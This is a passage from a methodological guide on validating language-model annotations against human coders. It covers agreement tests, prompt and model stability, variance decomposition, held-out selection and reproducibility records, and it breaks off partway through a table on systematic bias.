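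The main weakness of parity, where a model matches or beats the human benchmark, is that it becomes easier to achieve as people agree less. All 12 models achieved it in the studies with the least trustworthy labels. When the three authors coded speeches for emotive rhetoric, they agreed on 53% of texts and their alpha was −0.02. A model that assigned labels by coin toss would have agreed with each of them about half the time, with an alpha of about zero, and so would have achieved parity. Parity is useful evidence only when people agree well enough for their own labels to be usable.

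The human benchmark in this replication was probably low. The coders had no training, trial round or discussion of difficult cases, because the authors wanted people and models to have the same information. They also wrote the codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5. The results are good evidence that recent models apply written instructions about as consistently as attentive people do but, as the authors acknowledge, they don't show that the models match a trained coding team.

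Two coders can also have similar agreement figures but make different mistakes, so it matters where the disagreements occur. In the seven more reliable studies, the models were compared with one person at a time. They matched that person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, but on 66% when they didn't. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, which suggests that unclear texts and rules caused much of the disagreement.

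### Comparing people and models on the same tasks

Comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other can mislead if the two figures come from different tasks. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) had people and Gemini 3.6 Flash match phrases in car adverts with entries in a list of each car's features. Kappa was 0.641 between people, on the 108 tasks that two people had coded, and 0.682 between people and the model, on 1,301 tasks. Because the tasks differ, the model's higher kappa may not mean that it agrees with people better than a second person would.

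The published rates of exact agreement were 67.2% for the model and 52.5% for people, but the mix of tasks alone could produce such a difference. The model's choices matched a person's exactly in 74 to 82% of cases when the person had chosen one entry or none (easy tasks), but in 34% or fewer when the person had chosen several (hard tasks). Suppose the model and a second person are equally good, each matching the first person on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. The match rate would be 69% on a sample with 78% easy tasks, like the model's, and 55% on a sample with 50% easy tasks.

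It is unclear whether the 108 tasks that two people coded were harder. Ventirozos and colleagues point out the difference in samples and conclude only that the model is as reliable as an additional person, but even that conclusion depends on comparable samples. Calculating the model's agreement with people on the same 108 tasks would solve this problem. Ventirozos and colleagues also developed the prompt on the 1,301 tasks used for the comparison, which probably raised the model's score.

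### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even when everyone codes the same tasks, a small difference between people and a model may be due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model represents a group of coders as well as one of its members does. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model code the same random sample of tasks. Between 50 and 100 tasks are usually enough.
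2. The researcher sets one person aside and scores that person and the model on how well they match the remaining people on each task. For categories, the score is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numbers, it is the negative root mean squared difference from their labels, so that a higher score is better.
3. The researcher calculates the share of tasks on which the model scored at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scored at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both shares.
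4. A paired t-test shows whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε:

   t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is the person's share minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across tasks, and n is the number of tasks. The model wins against this person if t is low enough to be statistically significant.
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits false wins across several related tests.
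6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose coders A and B assign the invoice task to an accountant, coder C assigns it to a bookkeeping clerk, and the model chooses accountant.

| Person set aside | Model's score | Person's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| C | 1 | 0 | The model is closer to the group |

Suppose that over 100 tasks, the person set aside is closer to the group on 15, the model is closer on 12, and they tie on 73. The shares are 88% for the person and 85% for the model, so d is 0.03. If ε is 0.15, t is about −2.3 and the p-value is about 0.01. If the figures are the same for all three people, the model wins against each of them, even after the correction. But if ε is 0.10, the p-value is about 0.09 and the model wins against none of them.

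The allowance, ε, reflects how much cheaper and easier the model is to use than a human coder. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model can therefore trail an expert by more than a crowd worker and still pass. This suits researchers who want to save money, but those who care mainly about accuracy may want a small ε for experts too. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose and justify ε before seeing the results.

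Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied between properties within a dataset. For example, all the models tested on rating images of skin lesions passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape.

When a task property has many categories, a model can gain ties on the test without agreeing with anyone. For example, the person set aside might choose "auditor" and the model "tax adviser", while the two remaining people choose "accountant" and "bookkeeping clerk". The person set aside and the model would both score zero, so they would tie. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that adding categories made the test easier to pass when the people were unreliable. They recommend reporting how much the people agree and using a smaller ε when agreement is low.

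A model can also pass by giving the most common label. In one dataset, people gave 89% of article summaries the top score for consistency. A small Mistral model passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings across the whole dataset correlated with people's at only 0.12.

The same problem arises when a property is rare. Suppose three people correctly find a property in 5 of 100 tasks, while a model answers "absent" every time. Each person is closer to the group on 5 tasks and ties with the model on 95, so d is 0.05. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.01 for each person, so the model passes even though it never finds the property. Its alpha with the people is about zero. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to rare labels.

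### Testing parity with changing groups of coders

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to code every task in the sample. Large projects often divide the work, so each task has several labels but the coders differ from task to task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly resamples the tasks and draws the same number of human labels for each, usually a few. It calculates alpha for these labels, then replaces one human label per task with the model's and calculates alpha again. The model passes if alpha falls by no more than an allowed amount in at least 95% of the samples.

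The allowance is a share of the people's disagreement, which is 1 minus their alpha. Suppose three people code each task with an alpha of 0.60, and the researcher lets disagreement rise by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.44. Alpha must then stay above 0.56. The mixed panel's alpha understates the model's shortfall, because one of the panel's three pairs is still two people. If that pair's alpha stays at 0.60, the model's average alpha with the people needs to be only about 0.54.

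This test would reject the model that always answers "absent". If the people agree perfectly, the allowance is zero, and replacing one of them with the model lowers alpha. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between the people is at least 0.2. Agreement at that level may show some shared judgement, but it is far too low a minimum for relying on individual labels.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. Results depended strongly on the dataset, so passing on one coding job is little evidence that a model will pass on another.

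Trying many prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues tested 523 prompt configurations across 15 models that graded German students' written answers (*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, 2026). Models passed the Alternative Annotator Test on 90 of 103 grading criteria. If 523 unsuitable configurations each had a 5% chance of passing, about 26 would pass, so the chosen configuration needs a retest on new tasks.

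### Preserving the study's findings

Researchers usually want labels in order to learn something else, such as whether planning tasks defeat AI systems. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, therefore call a model's coding reliable only if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the model's labels differ from human labels no more than two independent sets of human labels differ from each other.
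- Findings: the model's labels lead to the same conclusions about how the coded property relates to the outcome.

They tested both conditions on messages from three published experiments in which people played economic games. Three research assistants recoded the messages, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat each coded them five times. The researchers combined the labels by majority vote. Across 16 categories, kappa averaged 0.750 between the models and the assistants, and 0.682 between the assistants and the original coders.

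The original coders had followed different procedures, which may have lowered the agreement measured between humans. Baranski and colleagues therefore also compared individual coders who had received the same materials. Kappa averaged 0.681 between one model and one human assistant, and 0.668 between two human assistants. The models met the agreement condition in both comparisons.

For the findings condition, the researchers repeated 12 statistical tests from the original studies, such as whether a promise made cooperation more likely. They counted an effect as significant if its p-value was below 0.1.

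| Labels compared | Tests with the same direction of effect | Tests with the same verdict on significance |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants and models | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Original coders and research assistants | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Using models therefore changed the results no more than using different people did. The comparison with a second human coding is important because changing a few labels can make a significant result near the cutoff non-significant.

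Despite these averages, the models coded one category poorly. In one game, three players had to divide a sum of money, and a player could write a message such as "50-50 me you?" to propose that two of them split it and leave the third with nothing. The assistants found talk of such deals in 40% of conversations, but the models found it in only 21%, and kappa was 0.462. After the researchers explained the players' shorthand in the prompt, the models found such talk in 43% of conversations and kappa rose to 0.758. Adding clear examples or having the models rewrite the prompt barely changed the result. The researchers had discovered the shorthand by reading disagreements in the same data, so the improved kappa may be somewhat too high.

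### Why good agreement may not preserve a finding

Baranski and colleagues use a simulation to explain why the findings condition isn't redundant. Two people each label 90% of 225 messages correctly, and their errors are unrelated, so they agree with each other on 82% of the messages. A model that imitates one of them also matches that person on 82%. By the parity standard, the model is as good as the second person. But it repeats most of the first person's mistakes and adds its own, so only about 76% of its labels are correct.

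In the simulation, messages with a certain content make the receiver 15 percentage points more likely to take an action. The typical estimate is about 12 points with the first person's labels and about 8 with the model's. In 36% of the simulated datasets that met the agreement condition, one set of labels gave a significant effect and the other didn't. Two human coders would also produce some mismatches by chance, but in 94% of the datasets where the results differed, the person's labels gave the significant result, so the extra errors in the model's labels were an important cause.

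The result depends on the assumption that the model imitates a particular person. A model given only the codebook has no particular person to imitate. The assumption becomes more realistic when researchers fill the prompt with one coder's examples or keep revising it until the model reproduces that coder's labels. Researchers can reduce the risk from such imitation by comparing the final labels with those of someone who didn't help write the prompt.

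Suppose a researcher has people code 300 tasks for whether they require planning, then calculates the gap in success rates between tasks that do and tasks that don't. A model's labels for the same tasks should give a similar gap. The researcher should report both estimates with an interval for the difference between them, because checking only whether both are significant can mislead. If human labels give a gap of 20 percentage points and the model's give 12, both might be significant, but the model's labels preserve only the direction of the finding. With a small sample, both might be non-significant just because there are too few tasks.

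### Why published comparisons disagree

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost (cited in Haman). Later results have varied widely. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the least favourable. Seven models coded 121 features of rituals in 567 excerpts from anthropologists' accounts. Two people also coded every excerpt for six features that involved people moving or singing in time with each other. Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.57 between the two human coders and 0.23 between the models.

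The second figure reflects disagreement among the models, not how well they agreed with people. It also includes Llama 3.2, a very small model that marked the features as present almost every time. Six of the 21 pairs of models include Llama. If kappa was about zero for those six, it averaged about 0.32 for the other 15, still well below the human figure. Compared with human labels, the best model had an average F1 of 0.54 on the six features. On the 115 others, nearly all coded by a single expert, the best F1 was 0.41.

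| Study | Material | Human coders | Agreement between people | Result for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* | Political texts from 14 studies | Three PhD students, untrained for the task | Alpha 0.61 and 0.28 in the two halves | Alpha 0.47–0.64 and 0.29–0.44 with people, except for the oldest model |
| Goodall and colleagues | Excerpts about rituals | Two people for six features | Kappa 0.57 | Kappa 0.23 between models |
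| Marston and colleagues | Synthetic interviews | Two experienced coders | Alpha 0.938 | Alpha of 0.80 or more for 32 of 46 configurations |
| Haman | Synthetic posts about research | None; three models set the labels | Not measured | The best low-cost models matched 97–99% of labels |

Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, can't show whether a model could replace a person, because its labels came from other models. In the other three studies, the human agreement that a model has to match depends partly on the coders' training. The experienced coders in the humanitarian study had definitions and rules for competing needs, so a model would have needed an alpha of about 0.94 to match them. It could match untrained coders with thin codebooks at a much lower alpha. A model with an alpha of 0.60 could therefore pass in one study and fail in another, even if it coded equally well in both.

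Models also do better with properties that the text states outright. In the ethnographic study, the best models had an F1 above 0.60 for features such as dancing or whether a ritual was a funeral, but below 0.30 for features that required inference, such as participants' psychological discomfort. In ContentBench, the 59 models recognised an average of 52% of sarcastic criticism items, compared with 93 to 96% of items in the other four categories. It is likewise easier to code whether a task comes with a spreadsheet than whether it requires tact.

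Models did worse on long texts, but length explains only a small part of the difference in performance. Goodall and colleagues found that the choice of model and prompt explained about 36% of the variation in F1 between excerpts, and adding length and other text characteristics raised this to only 39%. The type of feature mattered much more in predicting whether a model would identify a feature that was present. The odds of a correct answer were 90% lower for features with several options than for yes-or-no features. Some of that gap is unavoidable because more options leave more ways to be wrong, but it is still a reason for caution when using a model to code demand levels from 0 to 5.

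Newer models and reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before answering, have improved results considerably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, matched only 80% of the labels in the half of ContentBench with equal numbers of each category. In the humanitarian study, Claude Haiku 4.5's alpha rose from 0.606 without reasoning to 0.815 with it. But results still depend on the material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an alpha of 0.838 on the humanitarian interviews with reasoning, but an F1 of only 0.39 on the 115 ritual features. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the gap is large. The newest model in these four studies dates from April 2026, so current models may do better.

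A short benchmark question that explicitly states the property resembles the material on which models did well. A long task with many files, where the coder has to infer the demand level, is closer to the ethnographic excerpts. Published results can help a researcher decide which properties need the most human checking, but they can't replace testing the model on the actual tasks.

### Making the decision for one property

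It makes sense to check agreement between people first, because parity and the comparison of findings both depend on usable human labels. Suppose a researcher requires an alpha of at least 0.80, allows the model to fall up to 0.05 below the human figure, and has estimates precise enough to compare.

| Alpha between people | Alpha between model and people | Do both sets of labels give a similar finding? | Decision |
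|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.84 | Yes | Let the model code the remaining tasks |
| 0.86 | 0.84 | No | Read the disagreements separately for tasks that AI systems solved and failed |
| 0.92 | 0.81 | Yes | Try to improve the prompt or model, or keep human coders if individual labels matter |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | Yes | Rewrite the codebook, because neither set of labels is reliable |

The third model meets the threshold but doesn't reach parity. Its labels may be good enough for a broad comparison of planning tasks with other tasks, but not for selecting individual tasks that require planning. In the fourth case, a similar finding only weakly supports the labels, because the people and the model may make the same mistake, such as treating every long task as one that requires planning.

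The decision may differ between properties, so the model might code occupations and the number of files while people continue to code planning. If people can't agree on planning even after the researcher revises the codebook, it may be best to drop the property or replace it with a narrower one, such as whether the task requires putting several actions in order.

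## Testing whether labels survive a change of prompt, run or model

If a model agrees well with people on which tasks in a sample require planning, a researcher may let it code the rest. But that agreement was measured with a single configuration, usually one model, one prompt and one run. If rewording the prompt without changing its meaning would change the label of one task in ten, another team could follow the same codebook and reach different conclusions.

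Labels can vary with the run, the prompt or the model, and each needs its own test:

- Run: send the same prompt to the same model again.
- Prompt: reword or reorder the prompt without changing any definition.
- Model: give the same prompt to a different model.

In each test, the researcher varies only the run, prompt or model and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, treating each variant as a coder. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) provides software that does this for runs and prompts. The tests need no human labels, so a researcher can do them before paying anyone to code. If alpha is low, revising the prompt, the definition or the choice of model is cheaper at that point than later. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends trying several paraphrases of the prompt on a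 subset of the texts, which costs even less.

### Repeated runs and temperature zero

Barrie and colleagues run one prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts. They recalculate alpha after each run, which shows how many runs it takes to stabilize. They also compare each run with the previous one to see how much the labels fluctuate.

Runs differ because a model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model rating the invoice task's level of quantitative reasoning gives "2" a probability of 55% and "3" a probability of 45%. At a temperature of 1, it would answer 3 in about 45 of 100 runs. At a temperature of 0, it takes the most probable answer, so it would answer 2 every time. The labels would then agree even though the task is still borderline. If 3 is the right level, every label would be wrong instead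 of about half.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Barrie and colleagues explain that the hardware does many calculations in parallel at limited precision, and that tiny differences can grow as they pass through the model. Camuffo and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o which of two business descriptions was better. Over 100 runs, the probability it gave to one of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range stayed about this wide at temperature zero. The most probable answer was always the same because the probability never fell below 0.5. If the probability had been close to 0.5, a similar swing would have changed the label.

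Camuffo and colleagues recommend measuring run-to-run variation at a temperature of about 1, then producing the final labels at temperature zero. The higher temperature exposes borderline tasks, but it also makes labels vary more than they will in the final coding. To report the stability of the published labels, a researcher has to repeat the coding at temperature zero.

Labels can be very stable without being correct. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models read 1,350 news articles about companies and predict whether each would raise or lower the company's share price the next day. Each model coded every article five times at temperature zero. Alpha within a model ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. The least consistent model gave five identical valid answers for 76.2% of articles, and the most consistent did so for 98.4%. But the models were no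 better than about chance at predicting whether the shares would do better or worse than the market, with 48 to 53% of their answers correct.

This is an extreme case, because share prices react to news quickly and an article may contain nothing that predicts the next day's price. The models matched a news service's positive and negative labels for 76 to 88% of articles, so they could recognise tone consistently, but tone wasn't what they were asked to judge. A model coding how often AI systems will fail a task could make a similar mistake, giving the same answer every time based on how difficult the wording sounds.

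Invalid answers can also distort a stability figure. In the financial study, about 2.4% of answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". If a model labels the same item "positive" twice and "neutral" three times, its agreement is 100% if the researcher drops the invalid answers and 40% if the researcher counts them as disagreements. Publishing both figures lets readers see when a model looks stable only because it gave invalid answers on the hard cases.

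### Rewording the prompt without changing the definition

Barrie and colleagues paraphrase the prompt with a separate language model, whose temperature controls how far the paraphrases stray from the original. Researchers can also write the variants themselves, which is safer for a precise codebook because a small change in wording can alter a definition. The rule for dependent steps in the earlier rewrite of "requires multi-step reasoning" is an example of wording that a paraphrase could alter in this way.

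| Change to the prompt | Is the definition the same? | What should happen to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Must work out one result and then use it to work out another" becomes "must find a result that depends on another result the solver had to find" | Yes | They stay the same |
| The prompt lists D0 before D1 | Yes | They stay the same |
| The rule becomes "must do several calculations" | No | Converting twelve invoice totals changes from D0 to D1 |

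If a stability test includes a prompt change that would lead a careful person to different labels, a model that follows instructions well will look unstable. Someone who hasn't seen the results should therefore check that every variant of the prompt would lead a careful person to the same labels.

Camuffo and colleagues report that "minor design choices" shifted models' preferences between the two business descriptions by 12 to 85 percentage points. The largest shift came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the firm's founder, which arguably asks a different question. Among rewordings meant to preserve the question, replacing words with synonyms made a difference of about 3 points, which could easily be chance. Restructuring the sentence gave results that differed from the other versions by 8 to 28 points. All these figures come from a single pair of texts,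 so they show that wording can matter, but not how many task labels in a benchmark would change.

A model's scores can change when one prompt asks for several properties at once, and when the order of those properties changes. In another test, Camuffo and colleagues had models score one description of a new company on ten criteria from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores shifted by up to 9.6 points when it gave all ten in one answer instead of answering ten separate prompts, and by up to 4.5 points when the criteria came in a different order. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, shifted by up to 12.3 points after the reordering. A study that will code 18 demand levels in a single prompt should test stability with that same prompt and shuffle the order of the scales.

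### Changing the model

Megahed and colleagues found less agreement between models than within them, with alpha typically a little above 0.70. They used only binary labels and mostly small models. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the harder task of coding 186 claims from 50 papers on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Seven models from six companies received the same codebook, examples and papers.

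For each claim, a language model rated the strongest conclusion the paper's method could support, from 1 (a correlation) to 3 (a full account of the mechanism). It rated the claim's wording on the same scale. A claim had a "gap" if its wording was rated higher than its method. For example, a paper might show only that researchers can predict a sentence's sentiment from a model's internal activity, but claim that the model "encodes" sentiment.

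| Field | Alpha | Average kappa between two models | Claims on which all seven models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the method | 0.66 | 0.68 | 69.9% |
| Strength of the claim | 0.56 | 0.52 | 34.4% |
| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 0.56 | 41.4% |
| The model's confidence in its own ratings | 0.11 | 0.17 | 5.9% |

The kappas are weighted. Before seeing the data, Joshi and colleagues set a minimum alpha of 0.6 for the ratings of method strength and claim strength, and only method strength reached it. A paper usually states its method, and the codebook listed which methods belong at each level. To rate the claim, a model had to interpret words that researchers sometimes use loosely, such as "encodes".

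The study's main finding depends on which model is used. Joshi and colleagues report a gap in 53.5% of claims, but the share ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large. They recoded some conventional phrases more leniently and concluded that the share lies between 47% and 54%. That range is too narrow for a reader who considers the seven models equally credible, because it excludes most of the variation between them.

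The same model also gave different results in a different setup. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 53.5% of the claims when it worked interactively, with tools for finding papers and some human oversight. With a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of them, or 21 fewer claims. The tools and working procedure are therefore part of the configuration too.

The low agreement on confidence is a reason for caution about a common shortcut, having a model code everything and people check only the labels it is unsure about. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 4.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, so people would have checked almost none of its labels, although it often disagreed with the other models.

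Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed more than any other pair of models on the three ratings in the table other than confidence. A test that uses only one company's models may therefore make labels look more reproducible than they are. Camuffo and colleagues recommend using at least two independent model families when the stakes allow it.

### A crossed design

Each model in the interpretability study coded each claim once with the fixed prompt, so some of the disagreement may have been chance variation between runs. A crossed design separates the sources of variation by coding every task with every combination of prompt, model and run. With 100 tasks, 4 prompts, 3 models and 3 runs, this produces 3,600 labels. Joshi and colleagues estimate that 1,468 labels, including some from an eighth model, cost about $139. At that rate 3,600 labels would cost about $340, but the cost would probably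 be lower because most benchmark tasks are much shorter than the research papers in their study.

The researcher then divides the variance of the labels into components. The table shows invented results for a property with levels from 0 to 5. An entry such as "task × model" means that the effect of the model depends on the task.

| Component | Variance | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1.20 | Tasks differ in level, whichever configuration codes them |
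| Model | 0.16 | Some models give higher levels overall |
| Prompt | 0.02 | Some prompts produce higher levels overall |
| Task × model | 0.36 | Models disagree about which tasks are more demanding |
| Task × prompt | 0.10 | Rewording changes which tasks appear more demanding |
| Prompt × model | 0.02 | A prompt raises the levels of one model but not another |
| Task × prompt × model | 0.06 | A prompt affects particular tasks with particular models |
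| Run | 0.08 | Labels vary by chance within one configuration |

The run component is the easiest to calculate. Each task has three labels from each of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, which makes 1,200 groups of three, and the run component is the average variance within those groups. Statistical software can estimate the other components with a random-effects model, which compares the averages for tasks, prompts, models and their combinations after allowing for chance variation in each.

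The components predict how well two labels for the same task will agree:

agreement = shared variance / (shared variance + variance from whatever differs)

Two runs of one configuration share the task component and all three components that combine it with the prompt or model. These four components add up to 1.72. The runs differ only by the run component, so their agreement is 1.72 / 1.80, or 0.96. This calculation excludes the overall effects of the model and prompt because they are the same for every task. If the model and prompt also differ, the labels share only the task component, and agreement is 1.20 / 2.00, or 0.60.

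| What differs between the two labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Run | 0.96 |
| Run and prompt | 0.85 |
| Run and model | 0.66 |
| Run, prompt and model | 0.60 |

These figures are intraclass correlations, and interval alpha would be similar. A researcher who only repeated the runs would report 0.96, but if another team chose its own model and wording, its labels would agree with the originals at only about 0.60.

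Researchers can also use the components to decide what to fix. When the model component is large, some models rate every task higher than others do. This affects any count of the tasks that reach level 4, but not the ranking of tasks. When the task × model component is large, no simple correction will help, and researchers should read the tasks on which the models disagree to find out what the codebook fails to specify.

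Averaging several labels reduces only the variation from factors the researcher varies. The next table uses the same invented components. Its last column estimates how well each average would agree with one that another team made the same way with new models and prompts.

| Labels for each task | Number of labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration, one run | 1 | 0.60 |
| One configuration, 20 runs | 20 | 0.62 |
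| Four prompts, one model | 4 | 0.67 |
| One prompt, three models | 3 | 0.78 |
| Four prompts, three models | 12 | 0.85 |

For single labels, the protocol from Camuffo and colleagues requires at least three prompts with ten runs each, and recommends 20 runs and two models. With these components, the minimum of 30 labels per task would reach 0.67. Three prompts, 20 runs and two models would take 120 labels per task and reach 0.79, barely more than one label from each of three models would reach. Many runs are worthwhile only if the run component is large, so it makes sense to measure that component on 100 tasks before repeating runs on thousands. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

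Three models are too few to estimate how much models vary in general. Even if the researcher knew each model's average exactly, a 95% interval for the variance between models would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. It is safer to publish each model's average and treat the variance between models as a description of those three. For unordered categories, such as occupations, the researcher can calculate alpha separately across runs, prompts and models instead of dividing up the variance.

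### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

When agreement is poor, researchers often ask the model to reason step by step before it answers. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) on JUDGE-BENCH, 20 datasets in which people had judged texts for properties such as grammaticality and safety. Across nine models, step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with people in some cases and lowered it in others.

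The researchers also tried adding examples and rewording the prompt with three models on three of the hardest datasets, and again found no consistent improvement. On English-to-German translations, reasoning raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 8B's ratings and human ratings from 0.08 to 0.18. On conversations that people had judged for safety, reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 70B's kappa from −0.13 to −0.26.

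These models date from 2024, and developers have since trained models to reason before answering. In the humanitarian study described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 coded much better with reasoning than without it. More reasoning can also change the labels without making it clear which are right. When Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-5 compare two business plans with more reasoning, its average score rose from 54.6 to 65.0 and the scores became more spread out. The amount of reasoning is therefore another setting to test against human labels.

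### Choosing a configuration and testing it on new tasks

Comparing many combinations of model and prompt against the same human labels makes the best one look better than it is. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with AI coding agents. It used models to label several properties, including the type of each request, such as debugging or explaining code. For each property, two of the paper's authors agreed on labels for 100 items. The study then compared 9 to 11 models, each with 2 to 4 versions of the prompt, against those labels, and generally used the best combination to code the whole dataset.

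For the type of request, Qwen3.5-27B matched 76 of the 100 labels, the most of the 11 models. GPT-5 mini matched 74, and the average was about 70. A score near 70 on 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the 11 scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Chance alone would produce about that much spread if the models were equally good and their errors were unrelated. Models tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the spread due to chance, so some of the differences are probably real. But a two-label lead is far too small to show that Qwen is better than GPT-5 mini.

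In the earlier example of ten equally good prompts, luck alone raised the best score by about 6 points. With 30 configurations that each match 70% of labels in the long run, luck would raise the best score on 100 items by about 9 points if their errors were unrelated, and by about 7 if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. The winning score in *SWE-chat* probably includes some luck, but nobody can use the same 100 labels to tell how much.

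The paper by Baumann and colleagues describes no separate test set. It gives only the best prompt's score for each model, so readers can't see how much the wording mattered. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value and recommend further validation before using them in an analysis. That caution is appropriate because some of the paper's main findings rely on these labels, including that users resisted or corrected the agent in 45.7% of turns. The model that coded this matched 79 of the 100 reference labels on whether a user had pushed back at all, while the two human coders had agreed with each other on 94% of items before discussion. The researchers had chosen this model over a more accurate one because it was much cheaper.

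The remedy is to choose with one set of human labels and test with another:

1. Randomly divide the human-coded tasks into a selection set and a test set, and don't look at the test set.
2. Decide how to choose the winner, including how much accuracy to give up for a lower price.
3. Compare the configurations on the selection set, then fix every part of the winner.
4. Code the test set with that configuration and report the result, whatever it is.

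Any later change to the prompt requires a new test set. With 100 test labels, a score of 76% would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

When labels are scarce, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. The researcher divides 100 labels into five groups of 20, chooses a configuration using four of the groups and tests it on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each group has been the test group once, then combines the five results. The combined score estimates how well this way of choosing a configuration works on new tasks. The estimate is valid only if the researcher restarts the whole selection process each time, which is difficult when someone has already rewritten the prompt after reading the model's errors on all 100 labelled tasks.

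If several configurations score about equally well, the researcher could code all the tasks with two or three of them and check whether the conclusion changes. Choosing the configuration that gives the most interesting conclusion can produce false findings.

### What another team needs to repeat the coding

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* includes a checklist of things to record. Adapted to task properties and combined with details from the other studies, it comes to:

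- Model: the developer, the exact version, the service that ran it and the dates of coding. For a model on the researcher's own computers, also the hardware and numerical precision.
- Prompt: the complete text, the version of the codebook, and the order of categories, examples and properties.
- Settings: the temperature and other sampling settings, the amount of reasoning, the length limit and any tools.
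- Tasks: the exact text and files that the model received.
- Answers: every raw answer, the rule for extracting a label from it, and the number of invalid answers and retries.
- Processing: how the researcher combined several labels or merged categories.
- Selection: every configuration the researcher tried, with its score.

Baumann and colleagues publish their final prompts and many of these settings. They used the 5 March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort, and ran Qwen3.5-27B at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, a team that repeats the coding exactly should still expect some labels to change. They also merged two types of software project after coding because people often disagreed about which one applied, so another team using the same prompt without knowing this would get different categories.

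The date of a run matters because a company may change a model without changing its name. Bavaresco and colleagues ran their standard prompts on hosted models in June 2024 and their step-by-step prompts between October and December. If a company updated its model in between, part of the apparent effect of step-by-step reasoning could come from the update. The service used to access a model matters too. Joshi and colleagues, for example, reached four of their seven models through OpenRouter, an intermediary.

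Camuffo and colleagues recommend using an audit set to detect such changes. This is a fixed sample of items with known properties, such as labels that people agreed on. The researcher has the model code the set at the start and again whenever the model or its settings change. If reliability drops, the researcher stops coding until they find the reason.

An audit set also helps when a developer retires a model. If the developer gives notice, the old and new models should both code the audit set and a random sample of tasks. Suppose the old model puts 60 of 300 tasks at level 4 or above, and its replacement puts 78 of the same tasks there. If the researcher switches models while the benchmark is still growing, the share of demanding tasks will seem to rise from 20% to 26%, even if the new tasks are no more demanding than the old ones. The safest solution is to recode the older tasks with the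 new model. If that costs too much, the researcher should publish the two sets of labels separately and report the difference between the models.

If the old model is no longer available, its stored labels can still be compared with the replacement's. Other researchers can also reanalyse the stored labels, but nobody can reproduce them. The replacement should also be compared with human labels, because it could agree with the old model by repeating its mistakes. A model with downloadable weights stays available as long as someone keeps a copy. *SWE-chat* used Qwen3.5-27B to label requests, and anyone with the weights can still run that model. The ratings of each session's success came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which only Anthropic can keep available.

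## Finding systematic bias in a model's labels

A configuration can give the same labels in every run, and after every rewording of the prompt, while rating most tasks one level too high. Comparing its labels with human labels can reveal this bias, but only if the researcher checks whether the errors are mostly in one direction.

### What an agreement figure leaves out

Suppose a person codes 200 tasks for quantitative reasoning and puts 40 at level 1, 60 at level 2, 60 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. Three models code the same tasks. Each matches the person on 136 tasks and is one level off on the other 64.

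| Model | Direction of the 64 errors | Exact agreement | Interval alpha | Average error | Tasks at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
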